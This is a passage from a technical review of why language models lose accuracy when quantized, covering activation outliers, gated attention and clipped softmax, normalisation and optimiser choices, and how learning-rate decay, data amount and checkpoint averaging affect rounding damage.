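The rest of the advice has also become largely routine. *GradPower* (2025) describes a weight decay of 0.1 and clipping at 1 as its standard baseline, following Meta's LLaMA models. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) uses bf16 and the same clipping threshold, but a weight decay of 0.0001 with a peak learning rate of 0.003. If its software multiplies weight decay by the learning rate, as AdamW normally does, each step at the peak rate shrinks the weights 40 times less than in the recipe of Ahmadian and colleagues. Their results give little reason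 to expect harm at 8 bits, since weight decay made no consistent difference once they used clipping and bf16. But they did not test such a high learning rate or such long training.

A developer who already uses bf16, clipping and no dropout therefore has little to gain from this list. Weight decay and clipping also do not guarantee a model without outliers. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) trained a small OPT-style model with a weight decay of 0.1 and clipping at 1, though also with fp16 and a dropout of 0.1. The model still had outliers, and the paper changed the attention mechanism to remove them.

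## Attention and normalisation designs that prevent outliers

Weight decay and gradient clipping may have failed to prevent outliers in that small OPT-style model because its attention mechanism encourages them. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, who trained the model, suggest this in *Quantizable Transformers*. Later studies also point to the normalisation layers and the optimiser. A developer can change any of the three before training, whereas methods such as SmoothQuant adjust a trained model that already has outliers.

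### How a head that does nothing creates outliers

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes a score z for every token it can draw on. Softmax turns these scores into attention probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Every token also has a vector called its value. The head averages these vectors, weighted by the probabilities, and the layer adds the result to the hidden state.

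Sometimes an attention head should leave the hidden state unchanged. Its probabilities always sum to 1, so it has to attend to something, but it can give almost all the probability to tokens whose values are close to zero. Softmax uses exponentials, which are never zero, so the remaining tokens always keep some probability. With two tokens, reducing one probability to 0.01 takes a score gap of 4.6, reducing it to 0.0001 takes a gap of 9.2, and reducing it to exactly zero would take an infinite gap.

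Wide gaps between attention scores require large inputs. A normalisation layer gives each token's vector a standard spread before the next scores are computed, so an entry can stand out afterwards only if it was far larger than the rest beforehand. According to Bondarenko and colleagues, the preceding feed-forward layer therefore learns to produce extreme values in a few dimensions. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so there is always a gradient towards a wider gap, and the outliers grow as training continues.

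They based this account on BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters that fills in missing words. In two of its late layers, more than 97% of the outliers occurred at full stops, commas and separator tokens. The attention head linked to the most affected dimension gave nearly all its attention probability to these same tokens, whose value vectors were small. In a vision transformer, the same pattern appeared at uninformative background patches. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) later tracked the attention scores of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model during training. The largest score grew from about 4 to 10 while attention became more concentrated, as expected from this account.

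### Clipped softmax and gated attention

Bondarenko and colleagues tested the idea by giving heads an easier way to do nothing. Their first design, clipped softmax, stretches the probabilities slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

clip((ζ − γ) · softmax(z) + γ, 0, 1), with ζ ≥ 1 and γ ≤ 0.

If ζ is 1 and γ is −0.03, a probability p becomes 1.03p − 0.03, and clipping sets the result to exactly zero when p is below about 0.029. With two tokens, a score gap of 3.5 is enough to make the smaller probability zero. A clipped probability also has no gradient, so it doesn't push the gap wider during training.

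The second design, gated attention, leaves softmax unchanged and multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

sigmoid(G(x)) · softmax(z) · V, where sigmoid(g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)).

V holds the values, and G is a small function, learned separately for each head, that computes g from the token's hidden state. When g is −5, the gate lets through 0.7% of the head's output. A linear G adds less than 0.009% to BERT's parameter count and increased training time by 4% to 9% across the three kinds of model in the study.

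On BERT, both designs prevented almost all of the damage from quantization. Rounding weights and activations to 8 bits (W8A8) raised the ordinary model's perplexity from 4.49 to an average of 1,294. With clipped softmax it rose from 4.39 to 4.52, and with gated attention from 4.45 to 4.65. In clipped softmax, only the clipping at zero mattered. A version that could output exact ones but not exact zeros did as badly as the ordinary model, which is good evidence for the proposed cause.

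### Kurtosis as a measure of outliers

These studies measure outliers with kurtosis, which Shkolnik and colleagues penalised in weights. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, with distance measured in standard deviations. Some studies subtract 3, the value for a normal distribution, and call the result excess kurtosis.

Suppose a layer has 100 activations, half of them 1 and half −1. Their kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value. If one of the 1s becomes 20 and one of the −1s becomes −20, the mean is still zero, but the average square is (98 + 2 × 400) / 100 = 8.98 and the average fourth power is (98 + 2 × 160,000) / 100 = 3,201. The kurtosis rises to 3,201 / 8.98² = 39.7. On a symmetric 4-bit grid, the step is then 20 / 7 = 2.86, so the other 98 activations all round to zero.

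As with weights, the overall scale does not matter. Kurtosis depends on how far the extreme values lie from the rest, as does the relative rounding error when the grid is stretched to cover the largest value.

### OPT-125m with and without decay on the normalisation gains

Bondarenko and colleagues also trained OPT-125m, a model with 125 million parameters that predicts the next token, twice for each design. By default, OPT's weight decay skips the gains in its normalisation layers. The study tried both options:

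| Attention | Decay on gains | Perplexity before | W8A8 | Largest activation | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 15.84 | 21.18 ± 1.89 | 340 | 1,777 |
| Gated | No | 15.50 | 16.25 ± 0.08 | 36 | 59 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 15.96 | 39.46 ± 16.59 | 88 | 2,080 |
| Gated | Yes | 15.55 | 16.02 ± 0.07 | 9 | 19 |
| Clipped softmax | Yes | 16.29 | 37.22 ± 2.39 | 63 | 19,727 |

Gating protects the model with or without decay on the gains. Across all the gated variants, perplexity after rounding was between 16.0 and 16.4.

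In the ordinary model, decay on the gains made the largest activation about four times smaller, yet perplexity after rounding was higher. Smaller gains probably shrink typical activations along with the extreme ones, so the extremes stand out as much as before. Kurtosis did not fall, which fits this explanation. The results vary too much to be sure that decay did harm, but it clearly did not help. In the gated model, decay reduced the rise in perplexity from 0.75 to 0.47.

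Clipped softmax failed on OPT, and Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain why. *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (2024) reports a modified version that works for models that predict the next token.

Gating also became less effective as models grew, although the gated model still did far better than the ordinary one at both sizes tested. At 350 million parameters, rounding raised perplexity from 13.01 to 14.42 in the gated model and from 13.19 to 37.52 in the ordinary one. At 1.3 billion, it raised perplexity from 12.21 to 29.95 in the gated model and from 12.13 to 990 in the ordinary one.

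In the study's vision transformers, either gated attention or an extra normalisation layer just after the image patches enter was enough to prevent most of the accuracy loss from rounding. Rounding lowered the ordinary network's ImageNet accuracy from 80.75% to 69.24%. With only the extra layer, accuracy fell from 80.98% to 79.62%, and with only gating it was 79.16% after rounding. The study's main comparison is between the ordinary network and one with both changes, which fell from 81.01% to 79.82%, so it overstates the effect of gating.

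### A transformer block without standard normalisation

He, Noci and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* that uneven normalisation gains, already a suspected cause of outliers, cannot be the whole cause. They trained models with three kinds of normalisation, and all developed outliers. The kind with no learned gains produced the highest kurtosis. This agrees with what Ahmadian and colleagues found in the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT.

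The Outlier Protected block leaves out the usual normalisation before attention and before the feed-forward layer, and makes up for it with three changes. The block multiplies each update by a number below 1 before adding it to the hidden state, which keeps the hidden state from growing too fast with depth. It also normalises the vectors that attention uses to compute its scores, so that attention does not collapse onto a single token. The third change, which is optional, rescales the input to the feed-forward layer's activation function. At 1.2 billion parameters, a model with this block and a model with an ordinary one both reached a perplexity of 13.9.

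He and colleagues define kurtosis differently. For each of the d hidden dimensions, they take the root mean square activation sⱼ over all tokens and compute

kurtosis = average of sⱼ⁴ / (average of sⱼ²)².

The result lies between 1, when all dimensions are equally large, and d, the number of dimensions, when one dimension dominates. For example, if seven of eight dimensions have size 1 and the other has size 10, the result is 1,250.9 / 13.375² = 7.0, close to the maximum of 8. Values on this scale are not comparable with the 1,777 that Bondarenko and colleagues reported for OPT-125m.

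An identity in the same study links outliers to how alike the tokens' hidden states are. If the activations have a mean square of 1, it implies that

kurtosis ≤ d · average of (similarity)²,

where the average covers all pairs of tokens and similarity is the inner product of their hidden states divided by d. With 768 dimensions and an average squared similarity of 0.01, kurtosis cannot exceed 7.7. If all tokens look identical, it can reach 768. Similar tokens therefore make large outliers possible without making them inevitable. In one ordinary model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer whose kurtosis peaked above 1,000 was also the one where tokens were most alike, with an average similarity that peaked above 0.8.

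The optimiser matters too. Adam and its variant AdamW update each weight by

−η · m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradient, and v is a running average of the squared gradient. Dividing by √v gives every weight its own effective step size. A larger ε weakens this adjustment for weights with small gradients. SOAP, another optimiser, applies the same rule after rotating the coordinates, so it does not single out individual weights. He and colleagues trained OPT-125m with these options and rounded it to W8A8. Each row up to the larger ε keeps the changes above it, and the SOAP row returns to the original ε. Each cell gives perplexity before and after rounding:

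| Training | Ordinary block | Gated attention | Outlier Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings from Bondarenko and colleagues | 16.00 → 63.4 | 15.63 → 16.2 | 15.64 → 16.01 |
| No dropout | 15.53 → 105.9 | 15.08 → 18.7 | 15.15 → 15.78 |
| Higher learning rate | 15.40 → 59.0 | 14.99 → 17.04 | 14.96 → 15.60 |
| Larger ε | 15.19 → 216.2 | 14.78 → 15.54 | 14.89 → 15.62 |
| SOAP instead of AdamW | 14.80 → 16.43 | 14.65 → 15.64 | 14.71 → 14.87 |

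The Outlier Protected block never loses more than 0.73, and SOAP prevents severe degradation even in the ordinary block. Extreme outliers therefore seem to occur only when ordinary normalisation is combined with an optimiser that scales each weight separately.

The table also complicates two simpler recommendations. Ahmadian and colleagues advised against dropout, but removing it here increased kurtosis in all three designs and made the gated model lose 3.6 instead of 0.6. A larger ε lowered the ordinary block's kurtosis from 61 to 44, but its perplexity after rounding rose from 59 to 216. The 216 has a standard deviation of 87.5 from the choice of calibration data alone, so it is poor evidence that a larger ε does harm, but kurtosis evidently cannot be used to rank models that already round badly.

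At 7 billion parameters, about the size at which Dettmers et al. had seen outliers become widespread, the ordinary block's average kurtosis exceeded 600, while the Outlier Protected block's stayed below 10. Their losses matched after 6 billion tokens. He et al. did not report how rounding affected these models, so the evidence that the block protects accuracy comes from OPT-125m.

### Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

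In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested three changes together, each aimed at a different source of outliers. They used much longer training runs, with models of 1.4 billion parameters.

The optimiser Muon replaces Adam for most weights. It decomposes the gradient of a weight matrix into UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, and uses UVᵀ for the update. This sets all singular values to 1, so the update is equally strong along every principal direction and does not favour any individual dimension.

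Single-scale normalisation replaces the separate gain for each dimension with one number γ for the whole layer:

SSNorm(x) = γ · x / ‖x‖₂.

It can still adjust the overall size of the activations, but it cannot amplify one dimension relative to another.

The third change is to the embeddings, the table that maps tokens to vectors. Using Muon for the embeddings would have slowed training by a further 6%, so Park, Lee and colleagues kept Adam for them. To stop Adam from bringing outliers back, they added one learned matrix after the embeddings and another before the output layer, which spread large values across dimensions. After training, these matrices are merged into the adjacent weight matrices, so they add no computation when the model runs.

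They first trained six versions on 100 billion tokens. The table gives excess kurtosis, perplexity, and average accuracy on ten benchmarks after W4A4 rounding. For the last column, the model also applies a Hadamard transform inside its feed-forward layers. This is a rotation that spreads outliers out, for example by turning (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4).

| Training | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity before | Perplexity, W4A4 | Accuracy, W4A4 | Accuracy, W4A4 with Hadamard |
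|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 11.4 | about 100,000 | 26.5% | 27.2% |
| Muon for all weights | 361 | 11.7 | about 1,000,000 | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575 | 11.4 | 934 | 29.4% | 38.6% |
| The same plus SSNorm | 67 | 11.2 | 43.3 | 36.6% | 38.6% |
| The same plus embedding matrices | 703 | 12.3 | 99.7 | 31.0% | 36.3% |
| All three changes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.4 | 37.9% | 39.1% |

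Park, Lee and colleagues conclude that all three parts are necessary, because an outlier that forms anywhere spreads through the network. Single-scale normalisation contributes the most once Muon is in place. The embedding matrices alone worsen perplexity before rounding, but not when combined with single-scale normalisation. With the Hadamard transform, the two design changes add only half a point to what Muon achieves, so this simple repair after training can replace most of their benefit.

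No version in the experiment combines Adam with the two design changes, so it cannot show that Muon is necessary. The Adam baseline may also have been unusually sensitive to quantization. Its learning rate of 0.005 was five times the peak that He and colleagues used for a model of similar size, and they had found that higher rates bring more outliers.

For the final test, Park, Lee and colleagues trained one model with the full recipe and a baseline with Adam, each on a trillion tokens. Rounding lowered accuracy from 44.4% to 35.7% for the full-recipe model and from 45.9% to 26.5%, which is close to guessing, for the Adam model. Twelve open models of similar size from other groups scored between 26.2% and 29.3% after the same rounding.

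Better post-training quantization narrows the gap between Adam and the full recipe here too. With plain round-to-nearest at 4 bits, perplexity was 14,476 for Adam and 45.9 for the full recipe. With SpinQuant, which learns rotations after training, the perplexities were 14.94 and 13.66.

Removing outliers did not stop the model from becoming more sensitive to quantization as training went on. With the full recipe, perplexity after 4-bit round-to-nearest quantization rose from 19.4 at 100 billion tokens to 45.9 at 1 trillion, even though kurtosis stayed low throughout.

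The outlier-free model's heads still gave most of their attention to a few uninformative tokens, a pattern known as an attention sink. The Adam model produced this pattern by using a few huge activations to give most other tokens strongly negative scores. The outlier-free model used more balanced scores and spread the activations over many dimensions. Both can produce an attention sink because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The need for some heads to do nothing may therefore encourage outliers, but whether outliers form seems to depend on Adam and ordinary normalisation.

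### Activation rounding and weight rounding

Most of these gains come from activation rounding. Bondarenko and colleagues rounded BERT at several precisions, choosing the weight ranges to minimise squared error. The table shows perplexity:

| Precision | Ordinary | Clipped softmax | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | 4.49 | 4.39 | 4.45 |
| W6A8 | 6.49 | 4.56 | 4.71 |
| W4A8 | 6.52 | 4.90 | 5.02 |
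| W6A6 | 42.8 | 6.64 | 5.90 |

Reducing activations from 8 to 6 bits while keeping weights at 6 bits (W6A8 to W6A6) raises perplexity by 36 in the ordinary model but only 1 to 2 in the new designs. Removing two bits from the weights instead raises it by 0.3 in the new designs and by no detectable amount in the ordinary model. There is therefore no evidence here that the new designs tolerate coarser weights better.

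The ordinary BERT has a perplexity of 6.5 at W6A8 but 1,294 at W8A8 because the two results use different weight ranges. The W8A8 range extends to the largest weight, while the W6A8 range clips the largest weights, which happens to shrink the activation outliers later in the network. When Bondarenko and colleagues used the unclipped range at W6A8, perplexity was 598.

The Outlier-Safe models show the same division. The full recipe's accuracy is 0.9 points higher than Adam's after W4A8 rounding (40.6% against 39.7%) and 11.4 points higher after W4A4. Perplexity suggests a larger benefit at W4A8 than accuracy does, rising from 11.4 to 21.6 with Adam and from 11.2 to 12.2 with the full recipe, though the 8-bit activations may account for some of that difference.

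Park, Lee and colleagues also varied weight precision separately from activation precision, and the full recipe's perplexity stayed fairly stable down to 3-bit weights. Removing very large activations may have helped here too, since such activations amplify weight errors, and Muon may produce weights that are easier to round. The comparison cannot separate these explanations.

### Gates and outliers in released models

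Gated attention has since reached widely used models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025), which has gates on the outputs of its attention heads. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) examined this kind of gate. In the ungated baseline, very large activations appeared in the sixth layer and persisted through later ones. Gates that were often close to zero reduced these activations, but gates that were shared between heads or rarely near zero left them about as large as before. OpenAI's gpt-oss models (2025) take a related approach, adding a learned term to softmax's denominator so that the tokens' attention probabilities can sum to less than 1.

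These designs should make activations easier to round, but activation size is only indirect evidence of this, as the OPT models with decay on their gains showed. Dong and colleagues found that the normalisation gains in Qwen3-Next are generally below 1, which shrinks activations from layer to layer. But in a model with gated linear attention, which replaces softmax with a running memory, they found that the gates themselves were the main source of outliers. Clearing the memory takes a gate value near zero, and the inputs that produced such values were as low as −120, a problem similar to the one with softmax. Feed-forward layers are another source, because the common SwiGLU design multiplies two functions of the same input, which magnifies large values.

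Other changes to the architecture can bring outliers back. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) found that one recent change, attention residuals, preserved performance before rounding but greatly increased outliers and rounding error. The paper's variant, OASIS, restored stable activations and improved accuracy at low precision.

Developers can also prevent outliers without changing the architecture. *TWEO* adds a term to the training loss that penalises extreme activations, which reduced the largest ones from more than 10,000 to less than 20. Language models trained this way worked well at W8A8 with one fixed scale per tensor, a setup that usually performs badly when activations contain outliers.

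Models with the same architecture can also develop very different outliers. *S2D* (2026) compared three vision models that share a transformer design: CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2. Outliers became more severe in that order, as training became longer and used more compute. The models also differ in data and training objectives, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training length.

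## Learning-rate decay or amount of data as the cause of rising sensitivity

Many language models become more sensitive to rounding late in training, as the Outlier-Safe model did. One explanation is that training on more data makes a model more sensitive, in which case rounding will work less well as training runs grow. Another is that the sensitivity comes mostly from lowering the learning rate, which nearly all recipes do towards the end of training. Developers can easily change a learning-rate schedule, but training on less data usually gives a worse model.

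### Fitted laws for data and damage

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained language models with 30, 60, 110 and 220 million parameters on between 1.5 and 26 billion tokens. They trained the models in bf16, rounded only the weights with GPTQ, and measured the rise in loss, δ. It closely followed

δ = C · (D^0.51 / N^0.34) · e^(−P / 0.59).

Here D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings, P is the number of bits per weight after rounding, and C is a constant. The formula accounted for 97% of the variance in δ.

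Kumar and colleagues warn that the fitted numbers depend on the architecture and the data, so ratios are safer than absolute values. In their fit, ten times as much data multiplies the damage by 3.2, and doubling the number of parameters divides it by 1.27. Removing one bit multiplies the damage by 5.4, the same factor that the second-order estimate gives for going from 4 bits to 3. Damage also grew with data under round-to-nearest and AWQ, another widely used quantizer, so the growth is not specific to GPTQ.

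More data also lowers the loss before rounding, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Beyond some point, the gain is smaller than the added damage from rounding, so further training makes the rounded model worse. This happened at low precision in the 30-million-parameter model, which trained on up to almost 900 tokens per parameter. According to the fit, each extra bit moves the turning point to about 5.4 times as much data, so at 8 bits it lies far beyond any realistic training run. For models trained on well over 1,000 tokens per parameter, such as Meta's Llama-3-8B (about 2,000), Kumar and colleagues expect the effect to become noticeable at around 5 bits and to dominate below that.

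Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, reached a similar law from much larger models. They used Pythia, a set of open language models whose developers published checkpoints from the whole of training. They took 20 checkpoints from each of six models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and rounded the weights to 2, 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ. Their fit is

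rise in loss = 0.017 · D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 · P^5.4967).

For a model with a billion parameters, 200 billion training tokens and 4-bit weights, D^0.5251 is about 859,000, N^0.2261 is 108 and P^5.4967 is 2,039. The predicted rise is 0.017 × 859,000 / (108 × 2,039) = 0.066. The same calculation gives the other values in this table.

| Parameters | Bits | 20 billion tokens | 200 billion tokens | 2 trillion tokens |
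|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4 | 0.020 | 0.066 | 0.22 |
| 1 billion | 3 | 0.096 | 0.32 | 1.08 |
| 12 billion | 4 | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.13 |
| 12 billion | 3 | 0.055 | 0.18 | 0.61 |

A rise of 0.22 means the probability of the correct next token falls to about 80% of its previous value, on a geometric average. The last column is an extrapolation, because the Pythia checkpoints in the fit end at 206 billion tokens. Ouyang and colleagues extrapolate much further, to 100 trillion tokens, and conclude that rounding to 2 or 3 bits would then do severe damage.

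The two studies used different models and training data, yet their exponents for data are almost the same (0.51 and 0.53). This is the best evidence that the trend is general. But in both studies, the learning rate and the amount of data changed together. For example, a later Pythia checkpoint has been trained on more tokens than an earlier one from the same run, and its learning rate is also lower.

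Kumar and colleagues avoided that problem by giving each amount of data its own complete run, but their longer runs still spent more steps at low learning rates. If a cosine schedule ends at zero, the learning rate is below a tenth of its peak for the last fifth of the run. That is 0.3 billion tokens in a run of 1.5 billion and 5.3 billion in a run of 26 billion. They also trained their smallest model with a linear decay, and the damage from quantization again grew with the amount of data. A linear schedule also lowers the learning rate, so this check cannot separate the effect of decay from that of data.

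Ouyang and colleagues found that Pythia's weights change a lot between early checkpoints and very little between late ones. They suggest that a model whose weights have been changing a lot tolerates rounding, while in a late checkpoint rounding moves the weights outside their recent range. But weights also change less when the learning rate is lower, so this explanation doesn't separate the effect of learning-rate decay from that of the amount of data either.

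### Open models with a long constant phase

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues looked for training runs in which data accumulates while the learning rate stays constant. They used GPTQ to round the weights of hundreds of checkpoints to 3 and 4 bits. The checkpoints came from six open model families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters and 1 to 15 trillion training tokens.

The clearest case is SmolLM3, Hugging Face's 3-billion-parameter model. Its learning rate stayed at 0.0002 for about 10 trillion of its 11 trillion training tokens and then fell. The relative rise in loss from 4-bit rounding grew quickly at the start of training, then stayed nearly level for most of the constant phase, although by the law of Kumar and colleagues the damage should have more than tripled between 1 and 10 trillion tokens. The relative rise jumped when the learning rate began to fall. Dividing by a lower loss can't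 explain this jump, because a fall of a few percent in the loss can raise the relative figure by only a few percent. Accuracy on 12 benchmarks after 3-bit rounding followed a similar pattern but fluctuated more.

The early growth in SmolLM3 may help explain the Pythia results. The Pythia checkpoints in the fit cover 206 billion tokens, less than 2% of SmolLM3's training run. A law fitted to that range may describe how sensitivity develops early in training but fail when extended to trillions of tokens.

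The OLMo2 open models, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters, were trained in two phases. Damage from 3-bit rounding rose gradually during a long cosine decay of the learning rate over 4 to 6 trillion tokens, then sharply during a short, steep linear decay. In OpenSci-1.3B runs with very different amounts of data, damage also rose sharply as the learning rate fell.

Two families were less regular. Amber's loss spiked briefly during training. The unrounded model recovered, but damage from 4-bit rounding rose sharply, for reasons that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues could not identify. Apertus had large, fluctuating errors from the beginning, perhaps because of numerical problems. In both families, damage still increased as the learning rate fell.

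These runs are strong evidence that trillions of extra tokens need not make a model more sensitive while the learning rate stays constant, but they are weaker evidence about finished models. SmolLM3 went through its main decay only once, so its checkpoints can't be used to tell whether a decay after 1 trillion tokens would have raised sensitivity less than the one after 10 trillion. OLMo2's developers also switched to higher-quality data for the steep decay, which might have affected the model's sensitivity.

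### Decaying the same run at different points

To compare decays, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate of 0.003. They branched off copies at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in each. The final models had similar relative errors after 4-bit rounding, although the longest run used about eight times as much data as the shortest. According to the law of Kumar and colleagues, the damage should have nearly tripled. The error rose slightly during the constant phase and sharply during every decay. The pattern was similar with AWQ and LLM.int8().

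The study gives inconsistent lengths for the decay, 1,900 steps and 10% of the run, which would be 19,000 steps for the longest run. If every decay had the same length, the experiment changed the amount of data without changing the time spent at low learning rates. If the decay grew with the run, neither more data nor a longer decay made the rounded model noticeably worse. Either way, the result contradicts a law that depends only on data, model size and bits.

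Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also repeated the experiment of Kumar and colleagues at 70 and 160 million parameters, once with the original cosine schedule and once with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. With the cosine schedule, damage again grew noticeably with data at both sizes. With the warmup-stable-decay schedule, damage grew more slowly at 70 million parameters and stayed flat at 160 million over the range tested, while the loss before rounding could be even lower than with the cosine schedule. The schedule therefore changes how strongly damage depends on data, but changing it did not remove the dependence at 70 million parameters.

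### The peak learning rate and weight decay

Lowering the learning rate reduces the model's loss and makes the model more sensitive to quantization. Perhaps any model becomes more sensitive as its loss falls, whatever causes the fall. If so, learning-rate decay would be only one way to make a model more sensitive.

The learning-rate sweep by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues is evidence against this. They trained the same 160-million-parameter model at several peak learning rates, with all other settings identical, and rounding did less damage at higher peak rates. Runs with peaks of 0.001 and 0.003 reached a similar loss before rounding, but the run with the higher peak had a lower loss after rounding to 3 or 4 bits. The loss before rounding therefore can't be the only cause of the difference in sensitivity, and the higher rate had no apparent drawback.

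Higher learning rates also led to less damage in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2, even at equal loss, though the damage was smaller overall than in the 160-million-parameter model. OLMo2 was trained for 250 billion tokens at each of four learning rates, and the rate was then decayed over another 50 billion tokens. This result contrasts with that of He and colleagues, who found that higher rates bring more activation outliers. But their tests rounded activations as well as weights, while these rounded only weights, so a rate that helps with weight rounding could do harm with activation rounding.

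The shape of the schedule has a less predictable effect. In one comparison, a cosine schedule with a much higher peak learning rate gave a lower loss and less rounding damage than a warmup-stable-decay schedule, although its learning rate was the lower of the two for part of the run. At 3 bits, the cosine run's rounding damage rose sharply near the end, when its learning rate became very small. A constant phase is therefore not always better than a cosine schedule, and the peak, shape and final rate all need to be tested.

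Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues varied weight decay separately, using a version of AdamW in which the learning rate does not affect the strength of the decay. Among runs with similar loss before rounding, stronger weight decay led to less damage at 3 and 4 bits, but it had a smaller effect than the learning rate.

They also tested whether larger gradients could explain the jump in damage. The gradient's length tends to increase near the end of training, which could increase the damage through the first-order term g·δ. AdamC, a variant of AdamW, suppresses much of this increase. It also changed the length of the weight vector, but the damage from rounding was almost the same as with AdamW, so neither length seems to determine sensitivity by itself.

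### Long-context, reasoning and preference training

Developers usually continue training a language model after its main run, and these later stages can raise or lower its sensitivity. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues rounded SmolLM3's weights to 3 bits after each stage. Training on longer texts reduced the damage from rounding, but the next stage, which added general reasoning ability, greatly increased it. The damage then fell during supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and again during preference training, which teaches the model to favour better answers.

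Every stage adds tokens, so the number of tokens alone cannot explain the falls in sensitivity. But the stages also differ in their data, objectives and learning rates, and each happened only once. The results are therefore a good reason to measure sensitivity after every stage, but not to expect the same pattern in another model.

The published SmolLM3 is a weighted average of two models, with 90% from the model after preference training and 10% from a checkpoint of the reasoning stage. It loses less from rounding than either of those models.

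### Averaging instead of decaying

Averaging also helped OLMo2. For the 7-, 13- and 32-billion-parameter models, the developers ran the final learning-rate decay several times with the data in different orders and averaged the resulting weights into a "model soup". Each soup was less sensitive to 3-bit rounding than any of the models in it. Since those models had already gone through the decay, averaging can reduce rounding damage even after the learning rate has fallen.

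Averaging checkpoints can also replace learning-rate decay. At a constant learning rate, training on random batches makes the weights fluctuate around a slowly moving centre. Averaging several checkpoints cancels part of this fluctuation. If five checkpoints have independent fluctuations of equal variance, their average has a fifth of that variance. Decay also reduces the fluctuation by making each training step smaller.

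Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tested this with latest weight averaging (LAWA) on a 160-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. They saved a checkpoint every 500 steps and took the plain average of the latest five. Before rounding, the averaged model was better than the latest checkpoint but worse than the models with a decayed learning rate. After 3-bit rounding, it had a lower loss than all of them.

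The order reverses because the decayed models start with a lower loss, but 3-bit rounding raises their loss enough to outweigh that advantage. Decay can therefore be the right choice for a model that will run at high precision but not for one that will run at 3 bits.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also averaged published checkpoints of OLMo-1B, although they could not control the spacing of those checkpoints. The averaged model performed better than the final checkpoint both before and after rounding.

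### How much to average

An average of old checkpoints has less fluctuation but also lags behind the latest state of training. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, analysed this trade-off in October 2026. If w_d is the weight given to the checkpoint saved d intervals ago, and the weights sum to 1, then

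lag = Σ d · w_d and remaining noise = Σ w_d².

The noise is a share of the variance in a single checkpoint. For ten checkpoints with independent fluctuations, the formulas give:

| Method | Lag, in intervals | Remaining noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4.5 | 10% |
| Linear weighting towards recent checkpoints | 3.0 | 12.7% |
| Latest checkpoint only | 0 | 100% |

Linear weighting removes a third of the lag and adds little noise. Wang and colleagues derived a family of weightings that leave the least possible noise for each amount of lag. The family includes linear weighting, and its two extremes are the plain average and the latest checkpoint.

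The best choice in the family depends on the number of bits, b. In their simplified model of GPTQ, the total error is the error before rounding plus a rounding term proportional to

(squared length of the average weights + remaining noise) / (2^b − 1)²,

where the noise is now summed over all the weights. The denominator is 225 at 4 bits and 9 at 2 bits, so the rounding term counts 25 times as much at 2 bits. Averages with less noise should therefore do better at very low precision, and more recent averages should do better at higher precision.

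Wang and colleagues tested this prediction on OPT-style models with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, using GPTQ and AWQ. At every size and with both quantizers, weightings with less noise tended to do better at 2 bits and those with less lag at 4 bits. Each comparison used only six weightings, but this agreement makes the pattern fairly convincing. Lag may matter more in these runs than in most, because they lasted only about 15,000 steps. In a plain average of ten checkpoints 500 steps apart, the mean checkpoint age was 15% of the run, compared with only about 0.5% in the LAWA experiment by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues.

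The theory explains which average to choose, but it does not model a run with a decaying learning rate, so it cannot explain why averaging beats decay. The evidence for that is experimental. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, averaging gave a lower mean perplexity across 2, 3 and 4 bits than either of two cosine decays, with the largest advantage at 2 bits. The 125-million-parameter model had the following results before rounding:

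| End of training | Perplexity | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, latest checkpoint | 35.58 | 1,605 |
| Constant rate, weighted average | 31.79 | 1,385 |
| Decay to 1% of the peak rate | 31.31 | 1,859 |
| Decay to zero | 31.38 | 1,859 |

Averaging achieved 88% of the loss improvement from the better decay, and it lowered the trace, whereas decay raised it. This is further evidence that a model can improve without becoming sharper. However, the three models trained on only 11 to 16 tokens per parameter, so these experiments do not cover the very long runs in which Kumar and colleagues expect the most damage.

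### Curvature during decay

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tracked the Hessian of their 160-million-parameter model and found that its trace closely matched the course of the rounding error. The trace stayed steady while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly during each decay. Runs with higher peak learning rates also ended with a lower trace and a lower largest eigenvalue. These results fit their hypothesis that decay takes the model into a sharper region.

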